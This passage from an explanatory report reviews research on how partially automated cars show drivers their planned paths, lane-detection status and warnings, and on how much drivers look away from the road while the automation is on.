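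The car rarely follows a whole plan. It carries out the first part, then makes a new plan from newer data, perhaps ten times a second. In the example, the car travels 2 m between revisions, and the software can revise the plan 30 times before the car reaches the end of the original one. A driver who looks at the line for one second sees about ten versions of it.

A displayed path wavers if the car's successive plans disagree, as those from end-to-end driving networks can. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) introduced a measure of this disagreement. On recorded drives, the most consistent planner in a comparison by *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) scored 1.04 m for plans reaching four seconds ahead and 1.60 m for plans reaching six. A typical US highway lane is about 3.7 m wide, so a driver would easily notice a sideways shift of a meter, but a meter along the road could mean only a slight change of speed.

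A planner can also become less consistent as its driving improves. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), expanded training raised a planner's overall score on a hard simulated test from 50.8 to 56.1. But in the part of the test that continued each scene in simulation, its score for consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3. The training evaluated each plan separately, so it did not encourage consistency with the previous one. If a carmaker smoothed the line on the screen, the driver would briefly see a plan that the car had already dropped.

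### Lines, icons, announcements and pins

A drawn path is the most precise kind of preview, but it goes out of date fastest. Other kinds are less detailed and give the driver more time to think.

| Preview | How far ahead it reaches | What the driver can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn path | A few seconds | Whether the line crosses a person, a curb or a lane line | The reason, and often the speed |
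| Maneuver icon, such as "slowing" | The maneuver about to start | Whether the maneuver makes sense here | How hard the car will brake or turn |
| Lane-change announcement | Several seconds, if the car waits | Whether the next lane is free | Which gap the car has chosen |
| Destination marker | Up to the rest of the trip | Whether it is the right street or parking space | Everything the car will do on the way |

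Tesla and comma both draw a path for drivers who must supervise. The Cybertruck's display shows it as a blue line, and comma's openpilot shows it as a band on the road ahead. Reality View adds a turn arrow and a parking pin.

Drivers can easily mistake other graphics for previews of what the car will do. White lane lines on a Volvo's display show that the car has detected the road's markings, but it may not be planning to follow them. Neither of Ford's BlueCruise icons shows the next maneuver.

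Drivers may also read a preview quickly but misunderstand it. *Evaluation of Display Concepts for the Instrument Cluster in Urban Automated Driving* (2020) compared a conventional instrument cluster with one that rearranged its information to suit the level of automation. The 30 participants preferred the adaptive cluster and responded faster with it in a reaction-time task, but they made more errors. Accuracy did not differ significantly in a second task, in which they could see the display only intermittently. The experiment tested the layout of the whole cluster rather than a path preview, but it suggests that tests of how well drivers read a planned maneuver at a glance should measure errors as well as speed.

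### Do passengers trust a car more when they see its plan?

*Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments on this question. Participants in both imagined being passengers and had nothing to supervise.

In the first study, 280 people each watched a two-minute video of a simulated city drive. Twelve versions showed the planned path of the participant's car and the predicted paths of other vehicles, and a thirteenth showed no paths. The paths were single lines, double lines or cones. In some versions they changed from blue to red, or faded out, as the software became less certain. None of the twelve versions differed significantly from the video without paths in trust, perceived safety or mental workload. People understood the paths less well when the paths faded, and one person thought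 the transparent double lines looked like headlights.

According to the abstract, color conveys uncertainty best, but no option was clearly best in this experiment. The researchers chose a colored line for the second experiment partly because earlier work had used one.

The second experiment used a real drive of almost seven minutes, with paths calculated by working prediction and planning software. The 238 participants saw the car's own path, other vehicles' predicted paths, both or neither. Average trust was 3.71 out of 5 with the car's own path and 3.41 without it, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. People who saw the car's own path also rated its next move as slightly clearer, at 5.1 versus 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Workload did not change significantly. The abstract reports that showing other vehicles' paths improved perceived safety, but the results section reports no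 significant difference.

This experiment also suggests that viewers may need little evidence to credit a car with skill. A person drove the recording car, and the software calculated its plan afterward, so the line showed where the planner would have gone, which could differ from the car's actual path. No participant mentioned a mismatch, but the researchers believe it was small, so this doesn't prove that people ignored the line. Still, viewers who saw other vehicles' predicted paths rated the steering at 6.0 out of 7, while those who saw no paths rated the same driving at 5.1.

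The colors that marked uncertainty in the car's plan made one participant doubt that the car could handle the driving. Colley and colleagues accept that such displays may make some users nervous, but consider this desirable for people who start out trusting the car too much.

In *ExplAIn Yourself! Transparency for Positive UX in Autonomous Driving*, Schneider, Hois and colleagues (2021) combined a planned path with other live explanations for passengers, including a light strip, the speed and the street name. The color of the path faded when the situation was unclear. The live explanations reduced the harm that an automated trip could do to the passenger's experience, while further explanations in a smartphone app added nothing. This supports showing passengers the plan during the ride rather than explaining it later, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the path.

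### When the driver has to supervise

In *Designing user interfaces for partially automated Vehicles*, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) tested previews on 22 drivers, who had a reason to check them because they were supervising a simulated partially automated car. They drove on a highway with their hands on the wheel. When other cars merged in front of them from on-ramps, the automation braked or changed lanes.

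A tablet in the center console showed the traffic from above, with a pop-up message when the system detected a merging vehicle. In one of two versions, a second message then appeared in the same place to show that the car was about to slow down or change lanes. Each driver tried both versions with and without speech, as well as a drive with no display.

Drivers trusted the car most when they both saw and heard the maneuver message, significantly more than with either version that reported only the merging vehicle. When the maneuver message was only visual, drivers did not trust the car significantly more than with no display. They looked at the tablet for about as long whether or not it showed the maneuver. The researchers suspect that drivers looked up at the merging car after the first message and so missed the second.

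The plan may have appeared on the screen just when the drivers had the best reason to look at the road. Speech avoids this problem. When asked how they wanted to learn about maneuvers, 41% of drivers chose sound alone, compared with 18% who chose it for information about surrounding traffic. Kim, He and colleagues also cite an experiment by Basantis and others in which spoken or other audible notice of a maneuver raised back-seat passengers' trust and perceived safety more than a visual display alone.

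The result is similar in Level 3 driving, where drivers may look away. *How manoeuvre information via auditory (spatial and beep) and visual UI* (Kim, van Egmond and Happee) found that maneuver information improved trust and situation awareness without significantly increasing workload, and that the benefits were larger with sound.

Drivers braked in 58 of the 110 supervised drives, always after a car had merged 5 m ahead and the automation had braked hard. The display made almost no difference to how often they braked. Eight people braked in all five drives and eight never braked. The automation never failed, so braking reflected distrust rather than a need to intervene. Drivers also could not take over by steering. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of the displays would have helped drivers catch a bad plan.

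The study also gave drivers generous notice, with messages coming four seconds before the other car began to merge. The researchers chose this timing because most people in a pilot test trusted the automation more with early notice. They assumed that the automated car could learn of the merge from a turn signal or a radio message. If a driver cuts in without signaling, the automated car's plan will change at the last moment, and so will any accurate preview of it.

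### Is there time to catch a wrong plan?

The three-second plan from the earlier example gives a supervising driver very little time. Suppose the software has missed a pedestrian standing in the lane. At 20 m/s, the line on the screen first reaches the pedestrian when the car is 60 m away. The driver takes one second to see that the line is wrong and another 0.75 seconds to press the brake, then brakes hard at 8 m/s².

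Seeing the error: 20 m/s × 1 s = 20 m

Reaching the brake: 20 m/s × 0.75 s = 15 m

Stopping: 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 m

The total is exactly 60 m, so the car stops just as it reaches the pedestrian. If the driver notices the line one second later, the car hits the pedestrian at about 40 mph.

The driver could also have noticed the problem without the screen. To stop gently, at 3 m/s², the car would have had to start braking 67 m from the pedestrian. By the time the line reaches the pedestrian, a driver who can feel that the car isn't slowing already has a warning.

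Showing a five-second plan would give the driver three seconds to notice the error instead of one. But the software is most likely to revise the last seconds of the plan, and showing them may cause false alarms. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a 3.7 m lane in 2.6 seconds, so a path drawn through a crossing pedestrian five seconds ahead may be safe, because the pedestrian can leave the lane before the car arrives.

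Previews are easier to justify for lane changes and turns, because the driver feels nothing before the car begins to move sideways. An announcement can give several seconds' notice if designers make the car wait. Even then, the driver has to check the next lane, and has time to cancel only if the car doesn't find a gap and move first.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues is the most direct test of whether showing plans helps drivers supervise the automation more than showing detections does. They designed their display so that drivers could compare the two, for example by noticing a pedestrian who stood in the path of the green line but had no box around them. The boxes improved situation awareness more than the line did, which is evidence against plans being more useful to show, though the groups were small.

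*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (2022) did find better intervention. Fifty-two people supervised a partially automated car in a simulated city, where the speed control and the steering each failed once without warning. Drivers who saw information overlaid on the road where it applied took over significantly sooner than drivers with a baseline display, and fewer of them crashed, though many people crashed with either display. Among drivers who avoided a crash, the quality of the takeover was no better with the overlay.

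The study compared two complete display concepts, so the faster takeovers can't be attributed to a planned path or any other single element. The overlay's position on the road may have mattered more than its content, and a blue line on a center screen doesn't have that advantage. In an earlier simulation, Feierle and colleagues compared an overlay on the road with an ordinary head-up display. The 30 participants looked at the scene differently with the overlay, trusted it more and reported less workload.

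None of these experiments shows that displaying a planned path by itself makes drivers intervene earlier or better. The evidence for displaying uncertainty is somewhat stronger. Colley and colleagues cite work by Helldin and others in which bars indicating the automation's certainty led drivers to take control sooner and trust the automation less.

### When a mistake looks like a decision

A preview can also discourage a driver from stepping in, because it can make an error look deliberate. For example, a car may begin to drift toward an exit it shouldn't take. Without a preview, the driver sees the car leaving its lane and corrects it. If the display shows a blue line curving into the exit, the driver can see where the car is going but may assume that the navigation system has changed the route.

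In *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior*, Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022) studied how people respond to a maneuver they can't judge for themselves. Twenty-eight people rode in a simulated Level 4 car on a country road, in fog that limited visibility to 50 m. The car could detect traffic through the fog. Four times, it displayed the word for overtaking when it was 175 m behind a slower vehicle. The researchers told participants to cancel the maneuver by pressing the brake whenever they felt uncomfortable or unsafe.

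The announcement gave people time to object, and in three of the four groups they canceled 68% of the overtakes on average, although every overtake was safe. People in the fourth group canceled only 18%. They had a bird's-eye view of the traffic and could watch oncoming cars emerge from the fog where the display had shown them. A group with the same view but no oncoming cars to check it against trusted the system less than people without the view.

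Each group had only seven people, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is large. It suggests that drivers accept a plan more readily after seeing that the display was right about the traffic. This is useful when the plan is safe, but if the car then missed an oncoming vehicle, the same experience could lead drivers to let it overtake. The experiment did not test this, because it included no overtake that drivers should have stopped.

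## Do lane lines and status symbols tell drivers what the car is doing?

A preview of the next maneuver is of little use to a driver who is wrong about whether the car is steering. To show whether it is, carmakers use simpler graphics, such as lane lines that change color or a small steering wheel that lights up. Drivers can read these at a glance, but similar graphics mean different things in different cars.

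### Four facts behind similar symbols

A pair of white lines on the instrument panel could stand for any of these facts, depending on the car.

| Fact | What it means | What may still be untrue |
|---|---|---|
| Lane detected | The camera has found the lane markings | The steering function is available |
| Function available | Speed, lane width and other conditions allow the car to steer | The driver has switched the function on |
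| Function engaged | The driver has switched it on and the car has accepted | The car is steering at this moment |
| Function steering now | A motor is turning or holding the steering wheel | The car is steering correctly |

Each fact normally requires the ones above it to be true, but they don't guarantee it. Lane keeping assist, for example, steers only when the car drifts toward a line, so most of the time it is engaged without steering. Lane centering steers continuously, but it can stop where the markings are worn, even as the cruise control keeps holding the speed. On a straight road, the driver may feel no difference until the first bend.

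Lane lines and status symbols mean different things in Volvo, Mercedes and Ford cars. In some Volvos, white lines mean that the car has detected the lane markings, but dark lines can mean either that it hasn't detected them or that the function is unavailable. In the 2017 Mercedes E-Class, the lane lines may disappear when the cameras can no longer detect the markings. Both of Ford's BlueCruise icons mean that the function is engaged. A driver used to the Ford could therefore mistake a Volvo's white lines for a sign that the car is steering.

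Mode confusion often starts when a driver takes the symbol for one fact as proof of another. The dangerous mistake is to believe that the car is steering when it isn't. The opposite mistake is less dangerous because the driver has both hands on the wheel, though its resistance may startle them.

### What people misread in a Mercedes

In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by car insurers, published a test of how well people understand such symbols, described in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*. Eighty volunteers, who had no driving to supervise, watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of an E-Class with Drive Pilot, the car's partial automation system. The researchers asked whether adaptive cruise control and lane centering were active and, if not, why not.

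Half of the volunteers first received a brief introduction to the icons for the two functions. According to the journal article, *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface* (2020), the researchers also compared a simple instrument cluster layout with a complex one.

According to *IIHS Report*, an article in the trade magazine NOLN, almost everyone could tell when the cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead or adjusted the car's speed. But most people, trained or not, struggled to understand what was happening when the vehicle ahead was beyond detection range.

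AutoTrader.ca (2019) reports that most participants also couldn't tell when lane centering was active, because they overlooked a change in the lane lines on the display. Training helped. Digital Trends reported that trained participants generally knew what the system had done but often didn't know why.

Something appeared on the panel in the easy case, whereas the hard cases involved something missing from it, which is harder to notice and also ambiguous. A driver who sees a truck half a mile ahead but not on the panel may conclude that the cruise control is off, is broken or hasn't detected the truck yet.

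Drivers need to know why the car has lost the lane lines because the cause affects how long they will have to steer. At the top of a hill, the car may find the lines again in seconds, but on a road with worn paint it may not find them for miles.

The videos can't show how often drivers make these mistakes in traffic. The volunteers knew they would be asked about the functions, so they probably studied the panel more closely than a driver would. But unlike a driver, they couldn't feel whether the wheel was moving by itself.

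Two studies looked for confusion on real roads. *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study* (Wilson, Yang and colleagues, 2020) observed 21 drivers using a partially automated car in ordinary highway traffic. Later researchers cite it as evidence that drivers of such cars experience mode confusion and trust the automation too much or too little. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* analyzed videos of people using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S and found mode errors, complacency and overtrust. Drivers in both studies had to supervise the car. Because each study used one car with its own display, neither can separate confusion caused by the symbols from confusion caused by the controls or by inexperience.

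Experience may not solve the problem. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Mueller and others found that regular users of partial automation build habits around how the system behaves and what it signals. Poor signals therefore limit how good those habits can be.

### Checking the lane status against other evidence

A driver who knows what the lane lines mean can still be misled if the car shows them at the wrong time. Yang and colleagues used an audit method called CANDID-LKA to test how often this happens with lane keeping assist in ordinary cars on real roads. The drivers were responsible for the driving throughout.

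The recordings came from comma's windshield device, which runs openpilot. Some were from rental cars around Tampa, Florida, in 2024, and others from comma users across the United States. The device also recorded messages from the car's internal network, including the lane status that the car sends to its display. After removing clips with unreliable data, the researchers had about 11 hours (39,800 seconds) of driving in 13 models: eight from Toyota and Lexus, four from Hyundai and one from Honda. They deliberately used a collection of difficult drives, so the results don't describe an average commute.

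Nobody outside the carmakers can see what a car's camera software has detected, and no agreed standard determines when a worn line is too faint to detect. The researchers therefore used three signals, each of which can be wrong, to estimate whether the markings were poorly visible during each second of driving. The table shows what counted as a sign of poor visibility in each signal, and the researchers' estimate of each signal's accuracy.

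| Signal | Sign of trouble | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's lane status | It reads "not detected" | 47% | 84% |
| openpilot's confidence in the lane line | It falls below 0.5 | 80% | 99% |
| The driver's steering | Within 3 seconds, the driver steers harder than in 95% of that car's driving | 29% | 94% |

Sensitivity is the share of degraded seconds, those with poorly visible markings, in which the signal indicates trouble. Specificity is the share of all other seconds in which it doesn't.

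The researchers calculated these figures with a latent-class model, a method that medical researchers use to compare several imperfect tests for a disease when no perfect test exists. If three tests usually agree but one often dissents, the pattern of agreement indicates how often each is wrong. Here, three signals with two possible values each can produce eight patterns. The model predicts how common each pattern should be:

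share of seconds with a pattern = *π* × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × *a*₃ + (1 − *π*) × *b*₁ × *b*₂ × *b*₃

In this formula, *π* is the share of seconds that are degraded. For a signal that indicates trouble, *a* is its sensitivity and *b* is 1 minus its specificity. For a signal that doesn't, *a* is 1 minus its sensitivity and *b* is its specificity. The computer searches for the values that best reproduce the shares of all eight patterns in the data. The best estimate of *π* was 0.13.

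Take the pattern in which the car's status reads "detected", openpilot's confidence is low and the driver doesn't steer hard:

Degraded seconds: 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.039

Other seconds: 0.87 × 0.84 × 0.01 × 0.94 = 0.007

The model therefore predicts this pattern in about 4.6% of seconds, close to the roughly 4.4% in the recordings. It also implies that the markings were poorly visible in about 85% of those seconds, even though the car's status read "detected".

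### How often the display was wrong

By this estimate, the cars showed "not detected" in only 47% of degraded seconds (95% confidence interval 34% to 62%). A simpler count gave a similar result. In half of the episodes in which openpilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the car's status never changed to "not detected".

When the status read "not detected" during an episode, it typically did so from the first second. Smoothing that only delayed the report would have made it appear later. But the status may already have read "not detected" before some of these episodes began, possibly for an unrelated reason, so some of these reports may not have been caused by the same problem.

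The cars also gave many false alarms. Lane markings were degraded in only 30% of the seconds when the panel showed "not detected", so a driver who had learned to ignore the change would usually have been right. "Detected" was correct 92% of the time, but markings were adequately visible in 87% of all seconds, so a driver who never looked at the panel and always assumed that the car could find the lane would have been right almost as often.

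The results differed by maker.

| | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded seconds shown as "not detected" | 46% | 44% | 79% |
| Low-confidence episodes with no report | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Seconds per hour with a "detected" status but low openpilot confidence | 271 | 209 | 37 |
| Clear markings shown as "not detected" | 31% | 14% | 5% |
| Faded markings shown as "not detected" | 21% | 23% | 9% |

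The Toyota and Lexus cars reported faded markings as undetected less often than clear ones, the opposite of what a driver would expect. Across all the cars, the model of car predicted the status better than the conditions did. A statistical prediction based only on the model of car could tell a random "detected" second from a random "not detected" one 73% of the time. Adding the state of the markings, lighting, weather, traffic, speed and curves raised this to 80%.

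Honda's lead may be smaller than it looks. Toyota and Lexus cars transmit the actual state of the display, but the Honda transmits a lane-line probability, which the researchers converted to "not detected" whenever it fell below 0.5. Openpilot's confidence is the same kind of number with the same cutoff, so closer agreement is not surprising. What a Honda driver sees depends on how the panel converts that probability, and the panel may use a different cutoff. The Honda results also come from a single model and only 80 one-minute clips.

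### Short outages and long ones

The share of time that a display reads "not detected" can hide how it behaves. The audit therefore separates two rates. The loss rate is the chance that a "detected" status changes to "not detected" in the next second, and the recovery rate is the chance that it changes back. In the long run,

share of time "not detected" = loss rate ÷ (loss rate + recovery rate)

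and the average outage lasts 1 ÷ recovery rate seconds. Two imaginary cars show why the rates matter.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rate per second | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Recovery rate per second | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Share of time "not detected" | 5% | 5% |
| Average outage | 5 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Outages per hour | 34 | 3.4 |

Car A's lane lines disappear from the display about every two minutes and usually return before the driver has worked out why. The driver may soon stop noticing. Car B's lines disappear only a few times an hour, but at 60 mph the car travels almost nine-tenths of a mile before they return. A driver who looks at the display occasionally would probably see one of Car B's outages but miss most of Car A's.

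These rates help explain the odd Toyota result. On faded markings, the status switched to "not detected" about as often as on clear ones, but the total was lower because it seemed to switch back sooner. Hyundai's typical outage grew from 5 seconds on clear markings to 14 on faded ones. The true figures may be higher, because 63% of the Hyundai outages on faded markings were still ongoing when the one-minute clip ended.

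### What happened while the display was silent

Yang and colleagues call a second silent when the car's status reads "detected" while openpilot's confidence is low. There were 216 silent seconds per hour of driving. In 78% of them, the driver was in control, meaning they applied more force to the wheel over the next three seconds than was typical for that car. Most of these drivers were making a sharp turn at low speed and didn't need a prompt to steer.

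The remaining 22%, or 48 seconds an hour, are more worrying because the driver was applying little force and the car gave no warning. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more than when openpilot's confidence was normal and the driver was likewise not in control. This comparison adjusts for speed, road curvature and car model. The car moved sideways more than 50 cm in 46% of these cases, compared with 6% when both systems indicated that they detected the lane. On straight roads, the figures were 36% and 3%.

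The audit found no evidence that drivers respond to the symbol. They were 1.65 times as likely to steer hard after a "not detected" second as after a "detected" one, but this was because of bends in the road, and the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for them. The recordings don't show whether drivers had looked at the panel.

### Can another camera judge the car's display?

The 47% figure depends on the assumption that the three signals err independently. That is unlikely for two cameras behind the same windshield, since low sun can blind both. If they fail together, the model counts their agreement as accuracy, which makes the car's display look better than it is. When the researchers repeated the analysis with three assumed levels of correlation between the two cameras' errors, the estimate fell to between 39% and 45%.

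The data can't show how large the correlation is. The eight pattern shares add up to 100%, so only seven are independent, and the model has seven unknowns: the share of degraded seconds and the sensitivity and specificity of each signal. A good fit is therefore no evidence for or against the assumption.

A different correlation could make the displays look worse than they are. openpilot's confidence tends to fall in bends and at low speed, and drivers steer hard in bends. The two signals can agree because the road turns, even if the lane lines are clearly visible. The model may then count the turn as a degraded second that the car's display failed to report. The researchers did not test this correlation. They do show that leaving out the steering signal barely changes the result, because the cars reported "not detected" in 45% of the seconds with low openpilot confidence. But that figure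 relies entirely on openpilot being right.

About 55% of all silent seconds fell in sharp turns. In some of these turns, the car's camera may have seen the lane clearly while openpilot lost it, so "detected" may have been correct. The audit provides strong evidence that the two systems often disagree, but weaker evidence that the car is wrong when they do.

openpilot is also a fallible system. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that US regulators are examining five crashes in which cars hit stopped vehicles. Detecting a stopped vehicle is a different task from finding a lane line, so the crashes don't discredit the comparison, but nobody should take openpilot's confidence as the truth about the road.

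The researchers acknowledge a related weakness in the finding about sideways movement. They measured the car's position from openpilot's own lane readings, which are noisier when its confidence is low, so some of the extra movement may be measurement error. They reply that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the readings should be best. That helps, but the comparison still relies on seconds when openpilot's confidence was low, so those readings may still have been noisier. Satellite positioning accurate to a few centimeters, matched to a detailed map, could settle the question, and the researchers recommend it for future work.

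### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

A car can warn drivers directly when camera visibility is poor, so they don't have to interpret a lane line vanishing from the display. Tesla's FSD, for example, has an alert called "FSD Degraded". The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether FSD recognizes poor visibility and warns drivers in time.

NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 it had counted nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD did not recognize common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's records revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead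 or never detected it. A display that accurately showed what FSD detected would then have shown an open lane and no warning, so it would not have alerted the driver to the problem.

Tesla told NHTSA that a later update to the system for detecting poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had installed it, or in which cars.

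In 2024 Tesla changed the alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks what led to that decision and how Tesla tested its effect on drivers in a July letter to the company, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Without the chime, drivers will notice the message only if they look at the screen, and they may be trying to see through the same glare at the time.

The letter also asks Tesla to recreate what the screen showed just before and during each crash, and to provide the camera video and the car's planned path. Investigators could then check whether the display matched the road and the plan at those moments, which no experiment in this field has done. All nine crashes happened before Reality View, so the recreations would show the older icons.

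In March NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. This is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 questions, including those about the screen recreations and the full list of driver alerts, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla still had to answer the question about the missing chime by the August deadline. In early December 2026 the investigation was still open, and Tesla had not issued a recall over the warnings.

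## How much do drivers look at the screen instead of the road?

A driver has to look away from the road to notice a silent warning or a missing cyclist icon. Researchers have often measured how long drivers using partial automation look away from the road, but have seldom measured how much of that time drivers spend looking at the scene rendering.

### How researchers record glances

Ebel, Lingenfelder and Vogelsang (2023), in *Multitasking while Driving*, used a stereo camera behind the steering wheel of Mercedes test cars. The camera determined the direction of the driver's gaze from the pupil and a reflection on the eye, and software then assigned the gaze to an area such as the road or the center screen. The system recognized more than 90% of looks at the center screen. The researchers removed blinks and merged any look shorter than 120 milliseconds into the glances around it, because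 people can't control a look that short.

Other researchers put eye-tracking glasses on the driver. In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, a 2026 experiment on a voice assistant, software matched each gaze to footage from the glasses' forward camera, and the experimenters then checked every frame by hand. A cheaper method is to film the driver's face and have people judge where the driver is looking.

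All three methods usually treat a whole screen as one area. In a Tesla Model 3, the center screen holds the rendering, the speed, the map and the music controls, so a glance to check whether the car has detected a cyclist gets the same code, "center screen", as a glance to choose a song.

A rendering 12 cm wide, seen from 75 cm away, spans about 9 degrees of the driver's view, so an eye tracker accurate to a degree or two could separate glances at it from glances at the map beside it. Researchers would also need a log of what was on the screen at each moment, because owners can rearrange the display. When a windshield overlay marks a cyclist, the graphic lies in the same direction as the cyclist, so an eye tracker can't show which of them the driver is looking at.

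### Share of time, glance length and long glances

The simplest measure is the share of time the driver looks at the road, but it can hide dangerous behavior. Suppose two drivers are going 30 m/s (67 mph) and both look at the road 80% of the time.

| | Glances away per minute | Length of each glance | Total time away | Distance covered per glance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 12 | 1 second | 12 seconds | 30 m |
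| Driver B | 4 | 3 seconds | 12 seconds | 90 m |

If the vehicle ahead brakes just as a glance at the screen begins, Driver A will see it within a second, but Driver B may not see it for three seconds. Researchers therefore also report the average glance length and the share of glances longer than two seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels 60 m during a two-second glance, which equals the gap to the vehicle ahead at the commonly recommended two-second following distance.

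The two-second limit comes from research on manual driving. Ebel and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Klauer and others in which looking away from the road for more than two seconds doubled the risk of a crash. Nobody has established an equivalent limit for partial automation, as He, Kanaan and Donmez note in *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*. A three-second glance is less dangerous in a car that brakes for the vehicle ahead, but only if the software has detected that vehicle.

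### What drivers do on real roads

For *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) filmed ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week. The drivers had to supervise Autopilot, and used it as much as they felt comfortable with on a busy interstate. They looked at the road ahead 74% of the time and at the instrument panel 13% of the time. With Autopilot on, their single glances were longer, and so were their longest periods of looking away.

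The Model S shows its rendering in the instrument panel, and the map and music on the center screen. The 13% is therefore roughly an upper limit on the time these drivers spent looking at the rendering, or about 8 seconds a minute. The true figure must be lower, since the panel also showed the speed and the Autopilot symbols. These drivers also saw a much plainer picture than Reality View, so the limit may not hold for current cars.

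Drivers may check their speed less often when the car controls it. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that people in a simulator, where control passed back and forth between driver and car, looked at the speedometer about three times as often in manual mode as in automated mode. Drivers could therefore spend the same total time looking at an instrument panel, but less of it on the speed and more on the rendering of what the car detects and plans.

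Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) studied Tesla drivers' glances on highways around 290 non-emergency moments when they chose to switch Autopilot off. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, they report that glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. The longest and most frequent were downward or toward the center screen, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. Ebel and colleagues report that this share was 425% higher than in manual driving, which implies a manual share of only about 4%.

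Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer between glances away from it. They also made fewer driving-related glances away from the road, which usually include glances at the mirrors and the instrument panel. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers use their spare attention to monitor the automation on its display.

Morando and colleagues classify glances down and toward the center screen as unrelated to driving. That is reasonable for a Model S, but in a Model 3 the same rule would count a glance at a cyclist's icon on the center screen as a distraction.

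Drivers seem to look away from the road more as soon as they turn on automation. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners on highways, the share of glances downward and toward the center screen rose above 18% immediately after drivers engaged Autopilot. Boredom from a long stretch of supervising can't explain such an immediate increase.

### Longer glances while using the touchscreen

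In the much larger Mercedes study, Ebel and colleagues analyzed 31,378 episodes in which drivers used the center touchscreen, recorded over a year in more than 100 cars. The cars belonged to the company's test fleet, which employees also used for leisure trips. All the drivers had to supervise any automation they used. The researchers calculated the average length of glances at the screen in each episode.

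| | Manual driving | Adaptive cruise control | Cruise control and lane centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average glance in the median episode | 1.24 s | 1.32 s | 1.83 s |
| Distance at 30 m/s | 37 m | 40 m | 55 m |
| Episodes in the top quarter averaged at least | 1.64 s | 1.78 s | 2.70 s |
| Distance at 30 m/s | 49 m | 53 m | 81 m |

Glances were an estimated 36% longer with both functions on than in manual driving, after allowing for differences between trips and car models. The odds of a glance longer than two seconds were 3.6 times as high, but this doesn't mean that long glances were 3.6 times as common. If 20% of manual episodes included one, odds 3.6 times as high would correspond to 47% of episodes with both functions on.

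We can learn almost nothing from these figures about how much drivers look at a rendering, because the study counted only glances between a driver's first and last touch of the screen. It left out drivers who looked over just to see what the car had detected and didn't touch the screen. The study does show that the automation changes what drivers are willing to do on a screen. With both functions on, the odds that an episode involved the map were 1.6 times as high, and drivers made 73% more dragging gestures.

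A computer model suggests that drivers may look away from the road for longer with lane centering on simply because they have less steering to do, even if the car doesn't display what it detects. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) predicted glance length at different speeds, with lane centering on or off, and compared the predictions with data from more than 100 Mercedes test cars. The model slightly overestimated glance length with lane centering and underestimated it without, but it reproduced the overall pattern.

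### What the combined studies can and can't isolate

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with a total of 1,482 participants, to compare partial automation with manual driving. About half the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators. With automation on, people were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, but their mental workload was no different.

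The results of individual studies vary. In one project by Dunn and others, a sample of 30 drivers looked away from the road more with the automation on, but a sample of 120 did not. Kraft and others had 33 people drive on real roads for two hours and found that those using partial automation spent more time looking at a display and less looking at the road.

Part of the overall effect depends on the definition of distraction. Vasta and Biondi count gazes at instrument panels as attention to areas that don't matter for driving, so when a Model S driver looks down to see whether the car has detected a cyclist, that glance counts as evidence of distraction. They also excluded experiments with new software or interventions, so their result describes partial automation in general rather than the effect of any particular display.

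Studies are easier to interpret when they record what drivers were doing as well as where they looked. *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* compared how 19 drivers behaved when their assistance systems were active and when the systems were available but off. The drivers spent more time looking away from the road when the systems were active, and were more likely to be browsing on their phones. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people for four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist. By the last two weeks, they were more likely to be handling something distracting with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. This behavior had increased since the first two weeks in two of the three groups, and was common from the start in the other.

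Drivers handling a phone aren't checking the scene rendering, so at least some of the extra time spent looking away from the road is distraction. These studies don't show whether a rendering would reduce that distraction, increase it or leave it unchanged.

### Experiments that changed the display

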